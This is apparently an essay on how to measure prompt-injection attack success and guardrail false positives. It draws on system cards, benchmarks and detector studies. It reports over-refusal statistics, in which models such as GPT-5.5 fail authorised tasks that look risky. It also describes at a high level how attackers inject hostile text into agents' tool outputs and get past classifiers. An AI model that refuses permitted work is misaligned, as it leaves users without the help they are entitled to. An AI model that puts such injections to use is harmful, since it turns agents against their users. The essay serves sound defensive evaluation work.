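An attacker who can try again has a better chance than one who can't. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If every attempt has the same chance and no attempt affects the next, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Therefore:

Chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

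If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5 can be used to check the formula. They come from a newer benchmark of 1,130 indirect attacks across 28 scenarios, which Anthropic built with Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. They chose attacks that carried over well between models. Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The last column below applies the formula to the one-attempt rates.

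| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, reported | 15 attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The formula overestimates every time, and rounding can't explain the error. Even if the true one-attempt rate for Opus 5 were 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would give 2.2%.

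The likely explanation is that some attacks are much likelier to work than others, or that some scenarios are much easier to break. Suppose that in one of every 30 scenarios each attempt has a 6% chance of success, and that in the other 29 no attempt ever works. The average chance for one attempt is 6%/30, or 0.2%. Within 15 attempts, the attacker breaks the weak scenario with probability 1 − 0.94^15, or about 60%, and 60%/30 is 2.0%. This simple model reproduces both of the figures for Opus 5. The true pattern is surely less tidy, but any such unevenness pulls the result in the same direction, because many of the extra attempts go to scenarios that were never going to break. (In mathematical terms, the formula is a concave function of *p* when *k* is more than 1, so its average over unequal values of *p* is lower than its value at their average.)

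The unevenness matters only if it persists across attempts, as when the attacker stays with one scenario or keeps reusing one attack. If all scenarios were equally hard and the attacker picked an attack at random for each attempt, the formula would hold however much the attacks differed.

The error grows with the number of attempts. At 0.2% per attempt, the formula gives a 33% chance of success within 200 attempts, but in the model with one weak scenario in 30, the true figure cannot exceed 3.3%.

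Anthropic's computer-use test shows a gap of this size in real data. An automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards. All of the successes, about 15, fell in a single scenario, whereas the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios if the chance of success had been the same in each. Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern at a much higher success rate. The attacker broke 78.6% of the scenarios, although at a 17.8% chance per attempt, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have broken every one.

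The formula can also give too low a number, because an adaptive attacker learns from failures and may have a better chance on the twentieth attempt than on the first. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successes against several models came faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. It is safest to run the number of attempts that matters and report the results for several values of *k*, as Anthropic does here, instead of calculating one result from another.

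### Comparing one attempt with 392

The number of attempts each attack method gets can determine which one looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat in which Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% and GCG, an older method, had 31%.

For each harmful prompt, Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack counted as a success if a separate judge accepted it. GCG refined its attack over 500 steps, but the paper then generated and judged only one response per prompt. The 89% is therefore close to the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, while the 31% is the chance of success in one try. By the formula, a prompt with only a 1% chance of success per try would almost always yield at least one success in 392 tries, so the two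 percentages can't show which method is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also give GCG 392 tries, using the intermediate attacks from its 500 steps.

They also reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 100 prompts and 49 responses per prompt under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made the model's output more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it for many others from practically zero to a small chance, and 49 tries are often enough for a small chance to produce a success. Settings with the same average success rate for one attempt can therefore give very different results over many attempts.

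In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues used no attack method at all. They sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat as written, 50 times each with highly random output, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The 83% figure is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is, because the judges were not identical and some of the prompts turned out to break no rule. But the experiment shows that much of a method's apparent success can come from repetition. Researchers who propose a new attack should first show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of tries.

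Some attacks take more computing time per attempt than others, so giving every attacker the same number of attempts is not always the fairest comparison. Damianakis and Psounis compare attackers using the same amount of computing for each. Including training, one attempt takes 0.6 seconds of GPU time for their own attacker and between 2.9 and 14.5 seconds for the three others.

### What developers publish about their own models

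AI companies usually report attack success in a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests. Besides the benchmark of 1,130 attacks, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 covers three settings in which an agent might meet an injection. These are the results with extended thinking switched on:

| Setting | Attacker's budget | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
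| Computer use | 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser | 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 scenarios |

Without safeguards, coding and computer use have almost the same success rate per attempt, but the attacker broke 33% of the coding scenarios and only 7% of the computer-use ones. The rate per attempt matters more for a user whose agent reads one hostile web page, while the share of broken scenarios matters more against an attacker who can keep trying. The browser rates aren't directly comparable with the other two, because the attackers had 10 attempts instead of 200 and the attacks came from professional red-teamers.

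The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests are probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic used a stronger combination called auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. Every product that Anthropic tested in the browser has some safeguards, so the 3.70% describes the model alone and not what a customer would face.

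Anthropic presents all three as tests against adaptive attackers, but they differ in how much the attacker could adapt to Opus 5. In the computer-use test, an automated tool from Gray Swan called Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases. In the coding test, Shade had been trained on the same 40 scenarios with earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. This is closer to a transfer test, and an attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might do better. For the browser test, Anthropic does not say whether the red-teamers revised their attacks after auto mode blocked them. If they didn't, the 0% shows only that auto mode stops attacks written to beat a model, which is easier than stopping attacks written to beat auto mode.

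Only the benchmark of 1,130 attacks includes other companies' models, and the test conditions were not equal. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include them. Opus 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks, even though any such safeguards would have helped the rivals. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best of the rival models. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable, because participants had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the benchmark.

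Comparing results from different years is risky too. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, and 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The original safeguards lowered this to 7.6%, and improved ones to 1.4%. In the newer browser test, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards. Anthropic used a different attacker and different environments in the newer test, so these figures don't show that the later model was four times as vulnerable.

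Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported, but more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones, as they had in the 2025 competition. The two companies used different attacks, so GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate on indirect injection is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5. If OpenAI allowed one attempt per case, the corresponding figure for Opus 5 would be 0.2%.

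### Many successful attacks can be one attack repeated

A large collection of successful attacks may use only a few techniques. Suppose a test has 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are rewordings of one technique and the other 100 are divided equally among ten more. A guardrail that blocks only the common technique has a block rate of 90%, but an attacker can get past it with any of the other ten.

Research reported in November 2026 shows that this kind of repetition can do practical harm. According to Zorz, the PIPETTE researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

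Training on the larger collection, PISmith's, gave the weaker defence. In its worst result, attacks succeeded on 47.5% of 40 tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. That is only 19 tasks against 11, all chosen because they were easy to break, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference to repetition. An attack tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it across tasks, so the model trains on thousands of rewordings and learns to resist only a few techniques. RL-Hammer's collection was repetitive too, and by the researchers' measure both tools stopped adding much variety early on.

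Damianakis and Psounis cite another team's finding that adding automatically generated attacks to a model's training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The added attacks had clustered around two templates.

Repeated attacks are hard to detect by comparing their text. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include checks meant to force variety, but these measure wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates before publishing their counts, but only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario. They then searched the successful attacks for near-copies that spanned at least three scenarios, and found five groups. The largest contained 63 attacks and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In four of the groups, all the attacks in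 the group came from one participant.

Those five groups contain only 117 attacks, a small part of the total. But a search for similar wording misses attacks that express the same idea in different words, so the real amount of repetition is probably higher. In the 2025 competition, one template whose goal could be swapped produced violations on 58% of the target behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If each behaviour were counted separately, that one template would appear as many successes.

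Damianakis and Psounis propose counting successful techniques instead. They use a published classification with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and report the share of each in which at least one attack succeeded. Their attacker succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. No other attacker they ran exceeded 65%, although one, CtH, broke more scenarios at equal cost. The measure somewhat favours their own tool, because the same classification guided its search and determined the score. They also note that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six classes, so a model can do well on them without being tested on the rest.

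Measuring attacks by success rate or by variety can change which defence looks best. Damianakis and Psounis report results from ASPIRE, a testing system that counts each distinct combination of attack method, environment and consequence as one vulnerability. A search that kept exploiting what had already worked succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 vulnerabilities, while one that kept trying new things succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. Of the three defences tested, PI-Guard reduced the attack success rate most, but MELON removed 18.8% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that still worked.

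## Choosing the harmless cases that reveal false positives

A detector's false-positive rate can change a hundredfold depending on which harmless cases the tester chooses. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors, mostly small text filters that screen tool outputs, on several kinds of harmless text. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. But it flagged 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, and 66.9% of those in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

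The flagged outputs contained no instructions. A typical one was a banking tool's confirmation message, "Password updated". Another detector, PIGuard, gave it the highest possible score. Liu produced the outputs by running the tool calls that solve each task, without a language model or an attack, so they were almost certainly harmless.

Detectors flag harmless tool outputs partly because of their format, which is structured records full of field names and punctuation. Removing the field names from one set of AgentDojo outputs lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed its block rate. Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo tended to do the same in τ-bench, but their false-positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict their rates on either benchmark. A tester should therefore measure false positives on the kind of text that the agent will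 read. The rate on such text can be low. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 0.7% of those in τ-bench.

### Three kinds of harmless case

| Kind | Example | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | A user asks for a summary of this week's email | Estimating how often the system disrupts normal work | False positives may be too rare to show up in a small sample |
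| Looks dangerous but is allowed | A security engineer runs an authorised network scan | Checking whether the system judges permission or only appearance | The rate is usually far higher than in normal use |
| Legitimate task containing an attack | The agent must summarise a page that hides an injection | Checking whether the user still gets the work done | Damage from the attack and from the guardrail can look alike |

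A sample of ordinary traffic gives the most realistic rate, provided that its mix of requests matches the mix in use. The mix matters a lot, as Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* shows. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sent 1,000 harmless prompts to three unnamed cloud platforms in tests that ended before March 10, 2025. It set every filter to its strictest level. The platforms' input filters wrongly blocked these prompts:

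| Type of prompt | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Maths | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| General knowledge | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Image requests | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Code review was the only type of harmless prompt that all three platforms blocked. Unit 42 suspects that the filters misclassify certain keywords or formats in code as exploits. If each type made up a quarter of the prompts, Platform 2 blocked 2.4% of the code reviews, four times its overall rate, and Platform 3 blocked 10% of the code reviews and 38% of the maths questions. A maths tutor using Platform 3 would therefore get far more false positives than a software company would.

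Platform 3 had more false positives than Platform 2 but stopped only two more jailbreaks (prompts meant to get forbidden content out of a model), 114 of 123 compared with 112. These were chat prompts, though, and the platforms may have changed since.

Rare false positives are also hard to find by testing only ordinary requests. If a guardrail wrongly blocks one ordinary request in 1,000, a test of 300 such requests has a 74% chance of finding no false positives. This is a good reason to add harder cases, but the resulting rate should not be taken as the rate users will see.

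### Cases that look dangerous but are allowed

Two test sets for chatbots, XSTest and OR-Bench, established this approach around 2024. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran both on 21 open models. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, including a request for help with a website about debatable topics and free speech. It refused 4.22% in XSTest and 2.80% in BOLD, a set of harmless prompts about groups of people. (A high refusal rate didn't mean that a model was safer, since refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated across the models.)

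The PIGuard paper (2025) introduced a similar set for injection detectors, NotInject, whose harmless prompts contain words typical of attacks. PIGuard was built not to be misled by such words, but in Liu's test it still flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, so good results on trigger words evidently don't carry over to tool outputs. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), another test of detectors, states that its cases are meant to expose excessive blocking, not to estimate the false-positive rate in deployment. The same is true of most tests in this family.

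A chatbot test needs only a prompt and a reply. For an agent, the facts that make an action permissible may come to light halfway through the task, so recent tests use whole tasks with tools. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, began with harmful tasks that an agent could carry out in a simulated environment. They built three variants of each one with the same tools and a similar workflow:

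- a forbidden task that looks routine
- an ordinary lawful task
- a lawful, authorised task that looks risky

Yang and colleagues then ran 17 models and agent systems on 1,000 such families. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. Kimi K3 had the same safety rate and completed 58.7% of the authorised tasks, so that level of safety does not require a completion rate as low as GPT-5.5's.

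AI companies run smaller tests of this kind on their own models. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, on 61 malicious coding requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. It ran each request ten times.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |
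| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% |

Sonnet 5 complied with far fewer malicious requests than its predecessor did, but the share of permitted requests it failed to help with rose from 2.67% to 8.45%. Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures. The increase in over-refusal is less certain than it looks. It amounts to about 35 of 610 runs, and each prompt ran ten times, so as few as four prompts could account for all of it.

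The 8.45% over-refusal rate also applies only to security-related coding. In a later Anthropic system card, Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of harmless chat requests about sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, so its rate on security-related coding was 14 times as high.

### Legitimate tasks that contain an attack

Suppose a user asks for a list of tomorrow's meetings, and an attacker has hidden instructions in the description of one of them. If a detector withholds the whole calendar, it scores a true positive for recognising the attack, but the user gets no list. A tester who counts only tool outputs would record a perfect result and miss the failed task. Testers can reveal such failures by reporting how many users' tasks the agent finished under attack, alongside the block rate.

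Runs with an attack also contain many tool outputs that the attacker never touched. To find them, Liu made the same tool calls with and without the planted text and labelled an output as injected only if the two versions differed. One set built this way has 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones, so a detector that withholds every output whenever a run contains an attack would do badly on it.

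Attacked runs cannot replace ordinary ones when measuring false positives. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) concerns a detector for attacks that plant hostile entries in an agent's memory. The researchers first measured its false-positive rate on sessions where the memory was poisoned but a defence had prevented any leak. They then tried 4,160 harmless sessions in which agents were to look something up in memory and email a status update to their team. The detector flagged 41.2% of them. By design, it checks only the sequence of operations, so it cannot distinguish an agent that recalls a deadline and emails colleagues from one that leaks a secret through the same steps to a different recipient.

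In the same study, the overall rate depended on the mix of sessions. Adding 200 sessions in which the agent never consulted its memory before sending an email lowered the rate from 41.2% to 39.3%, with no change to the detector. Adding enough such sessions could make the rate arbitrarily low.

### Telling a wrongful block from an ordinary failure

GPT-5.5's completion rate in AgentBoundary was 28.7%, but the other 71.3% were not necessarily wrongful refusals, because agents also fail when they misread a file, call a tool incorrectly or give up. Yang and colleagues therefore count a failed authorised task as over-refusal only if the agent refused, stopped, gave an unusable answer or avoided a necessary step when a safe way forward existed. An ordinary mistake doesn't count unless the record of the run shows that the agent misjudged safety or permission.

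Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorised tasks, while an "uncensored" version of it completed 90.2%. The tasks were evidently within the model's ability, so most of the original's failures were probably refusals. SmolLM3-3B, a much smaller model, completed only 4.6%, but it also did poorly on almost everything else, so its low score is weak evidence of over-refusal.

In other recent tests, the judge's instructions separate unjustified refusals from other reasons an agent leaves a task unfinished. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the judge penalises an agent for refusing a harmless task, but not for failing one because of tool errors. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) has a separate label for justified refusals, so an agent that rightly waits for a required approval does not add to the over-refusal rate.

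A guardrail outside the model can be tested more simply, by running the same harmless tasks with and without it. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites such a comparison on AgentDojo, where GPT-4o completed 69.0% of the tasks on its own and 41.5% with a detector in place. The agent's ordinary failures affect both figures, so the difference of 27.5 points, or about 40% of the tasks it completed on its own, is a fair estimate of the detector's effect. However, this method measures only the net loss, so it misses any block that the agent worked around.

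Abaev and colleagues instead examined the individual failures of their guardrail, AgentGuardian. During a trial period, it learns which tools an agent normally uses, in what order and with what inputs, and then enforces those patterns as rules. They tested it on 80 harmless requests, half for a research assistant and half for an IT support agent, both running on GPT-4.1. Besides the eight false rejections reported earlier, they found six "benign execution failures", in which the request was legitimate but the model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. AgentGuardian flagged all six, but Abaev and colleagues do not count these as false rejections because the agent was actually doing something it should not.

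That is reasonable as a verdict on the guardrail, but the user's request was legitimate in all 14 cases. The false rejections are debatable too. Half of them involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and Abaev and colleagues say that these could arguably count as execution failures. The same 80 requests therefore support three different rates:

| What counts as a false positive | Requests | Rate |
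|---|---|---|
| False rejections, excluding unusually long or slow runs | 4 of 80 | 5% |
| False rejections as reported | 8 of 80 | 10% |
| Every legitimate request that AgentGuardian flagged or rejected | 14 of 80 | 17.5% |

The broadest rate depends heavily on the model behind the guardrail. When Abaev and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, execution failures rose from 6 to 37. Even the 10% may understate the rate in real use, because real users will stray further from the patterns AgentGuardian has learned than the test requests did. The researchers generated 100 harmless requests for each application by varying a few inputs, then used 60 to teach AgentGuardian its rules and the other 40 to test it.

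### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some false positives are deliberate. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that screen requests in risky fields such as cybersecurity and biology. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With a wide margin, the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests, and an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary may only gain access to something harmless.

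Whether such a block counts as a false positive depends on the definition. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
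| Benign | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, though the margin catches some |

A professional with full permission to test a client's network will still be blocked. This is correct under Anthropic's policy, but a customer whose own policy allows authorised testing would call it a false positive.

Anthropic does not always use the term "false positive" in the same way. Its explanation of the safety margin counts blocks of harmless requests inside the margin as false positives. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, defines false positives as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block". Read strictly, this definition would exclude harmless requests that the classifier blocks deliberately, so a company could widen its margin without raising its reported false positive rate.

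According to the same card, Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin because it is more capable at cyberattacks, and its classifiers will "continue to block some benign or borderline uses". But they produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. To check this, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model select the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The requests are realistic, though any labelling mistakes make the measured false positive rate less accurate.

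paddo's blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of 60% fewer false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards. This reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%.

These rates also change with every update. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. An update in August then cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Testers should date their false-positive rates and rerun the harmless cases whenever a classifier changes.

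### Costs that a count of blocks misses

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps pass it to a less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, so a tester who counts refusals may miss the block. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this switch happened on roughly 8% of tasks, most of them science questions, when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5. Anthropic says it notifies users of a switch, but the coding agent Claude Code recorded it in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. An evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with the other model's answers.

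Averages can hide how much blocked requests matter to the people affected. Another testing company, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 once with the replacement answers and once with every blocked request counted as a failure. Counting blocked requests as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

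The quality lost in a hand-over is harder to measure, because the blocked tasks may be more difficult than the rest. The best comparison uses the same model with and without the classifiers. Anthropic offers vetted users a version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to paddo. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks concern subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger than 5.1 points.

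Handing a request to another model may even weaken security. In one of Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, which paddo also describes, the safeguards handed 64% of requests to a weaker model. Every successful attack came through that model rather than through the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. The classifiers presumably handed over the requests that looked most dangerous, so Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of those too. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that the replacement models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

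False positives also add up over a task. AgentDojo tasks in Liu's test average about 3.5 tool outputs, and wrongly withholding even one can stop the task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs, but it flagged at least one output in 69.1% of the tasks.

If the agent finds another way to finish, as agents usually did with the guard that Kashyap and colleagues tested, a false positive causes delay and retries. The task completion rate does not measure this extra time and computing. A tester can measure it by comparing the running time and number of tool calls per task with and without the guard, and by recording how long users take to answer requests for confirmation.

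Finally, frustrated users may turn a guardrail off, as Jing and colleagues warn. This is plausible, but it is unclear how many do. Anthropic reports only that many users complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. Measurements of false positives on live traffic should include a count of the users who disable the guardrail, widen the agent's permissions or move to another model. These users are likely to be the ones it blocked most often, so when they leave, the measured rate falls even though the guardrail has not improved.

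## Scoring a run: what is counted and who judges it

After running the attacks and the harmless cases, a tester turns the logs into percentages. The same logs can give very different percentages depending on what the tester counts and who decides whether an attack succeeded.

### Prompts, tool calls, tasks and sessions

A text filter usually checks one prompt or document at a time, and a permission check looks at one tool call. Users care more about whole tasks and about sessions, in which they may give an agent several tasks. Because a task can take many calls, a very low false-positive rate per call can become a high rate per task.

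Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls, and a task takes 100 calls. If wrong blocks are independent of each other, the formula for repeated attack attempts applies here too, with wrong blocks in place of successful attacks. The share of tasks that meet at least one is 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%. The same calculation gives these results for other units:

| Unit | Harmless calls | Share with at least one wrong block |
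|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 1 | 0.4% |
| Short task | 10 | 3.9% |
| Long task | 100 | 33% |
| Session of five long tasks | 500 | 87% |

As with attacks, the formula fails when the chances are uneven across tasks. For example, a guardrail may wrongly block one unusual command that a few tasks use constantly. If each task makes 100 calls and 0.4% of all calls are wrongly blocked, the share of tasks affected can range from 0.4%, when every call in those tasks is blocked, to 40%, when no task gets more than one wrong block.

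Agents can also cause clusters of blocks. A blocked agent may try a slightly different version of the same command and be blocked again, which adds blocks without affecting more tasks. If it gives up instead, it never makes the later calls that might have been blocked.

The formula is sometimes accurate. For ProtectAI v2 in Liu's test, it predicts that 71% of tasks would have at least one flagged output, close to the measured 69.1%. Those tasks were short, though, so the match is little evidence that the formula holds for an agent that makes hundreds of calls. Counting the affected tasks directly is safer.

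Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate, despite its name, usually gives the share of the attacker's goals that were met, not the share of attacks that worked.

### Blocks that come too late

If an agent emails a customer list to an attacker and a monitor raises an alarm one step later, the alarm may help someone limit the damage, but the attacker already has the data. A tester who only checks whether the log contains a block would count this run as a success for the monitor.

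Sequeira and colleagues avoid this mistake in their tests of Agent-Sentry, the guardrail with the 96.8% block rate cited earlier. They count an attack as blocked only if the guardrail stops the run "at or before the injection action". They identify that action by comparing each call with the tool and argument values the attacker was aiming for.

Agent-Sentry records where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's prompt or an untrusted email. A classifier compares this pattern with earlier runs and decides most calls. If it is unsure, the software checks the values against a list from past legitimate runs, and a language model compares any call still in doubt with the user's request. In the better of the two designs, the classifier decided 96.1% of calls and the language model 3.1%.

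Because of the words "or before", a run also counts as a stopped attack if the guardrail wrongly blocks a legitimate action before the injected one. A guardrail that blocks 30% of calls at random would "stop" 51% of attacks in runs with one legitimate action before the injected one. The effect is probably small for Agent-Sentry, which blocked only 3.6% of legitimate runs. With a less precise guardrail, the tester should report separately how often it blocked the injected action itself.

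The 3.6% is a rate per run, and the runs average only about two action calls. If wrong blocks are independent, this implies a false-positive rate of about 1.8% per action call. At that rate, an agent that makes 20 action calls per task would have at least one wrongly blocked in 31% of its tasks.

The block rate also depends on how results are averaged. The published rates weight seven agents equally, but half of the 2,081 attacks target the banking agent, where Agent-Sentry blocked 98.7%. Only 175 target the shopping agent, where it blocked 90.3%. Pooling all the attacks gives a block rate of about 97.8%, so the miss rate is 2.2% instead of 3.2%. Equal weights seem fairer here, because the number of attacks per agent is a poor guide to real use.

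Agent-Sentry did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Sequeira and colleagues tested it on the original tasks from the two benchmarks they had extended, its block rate fell to 90.9% and its false-positive rate rose to 35.6%. In many of these tasks, the user asks the agent to take details such as an account number from an untrusted file, so legitimate calls look much like injected ones.

All these results come from replaying recorded runs, so every version of the guardrail is tested on the same calls, which makes comparisons cleaner. But replays can't show how an agent would react to a block. A live agent might find another way to finish the user's task or the attacker's.

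### Checking what the agent changed

A tester can decide whether an attack succeeded by checking its effects in a simulated environment. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which helped establish this method, simulates office work, a messaging service, travel booking and a bank. Each test case combines a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a certain account. When the agent finishes, a short program inspects the environment. If the money has gone to that account, the attack counts as a success, whatever the agent wrote in its reply.

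The first version had 97 user tasks. Pairing each one with every attack goal in the same environment gave 629 cases. Debenedetti and colleagues reported three measures:

- **Utility without attack:** the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
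- **Targeted attack success:** the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Models from 2024 completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best agents succeeded in less than 25% of cases, and adding a detector lowered this to 8%.

Later researchers have not always kept the condition about side effects. *SecOPD* (2026), for example, defines utility under attack as success on the user's task alone, so a run can count towards both utility and attack success, as it would if an agent paid the bill and also sent money to the attacker.

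*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) also uses the looser definition. It reports 50.0% utility under attack and 57.7% attack success for GPT-4o without a defence. These add up to 107.7%, so the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 7.7% of runs. At most 42.3% of runs were therefore both safe and useful, and the real share could be much lower. Testers can avoid this uncertainty by reporting that share directly.

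The number of cases can also be misleading. Version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo has 949 cases, according to *SecOPD*. All of the growth from the earlier version is in the office environment, whose share of the cases rose from 38% to 59%, so overall averages from the two versions are not directly comparable. The larger set also reuses the same user tasks and attack goals in many combinations, so its 949 results contain less information than results from 949 unrelated cases would.

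Programs that check the final state apply their rules consistently, but the rules can be wrong. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The check required the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right summary and one extra message failed. In other tasks, the planted text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could succeed. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed these problems, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2% on one type of attack.

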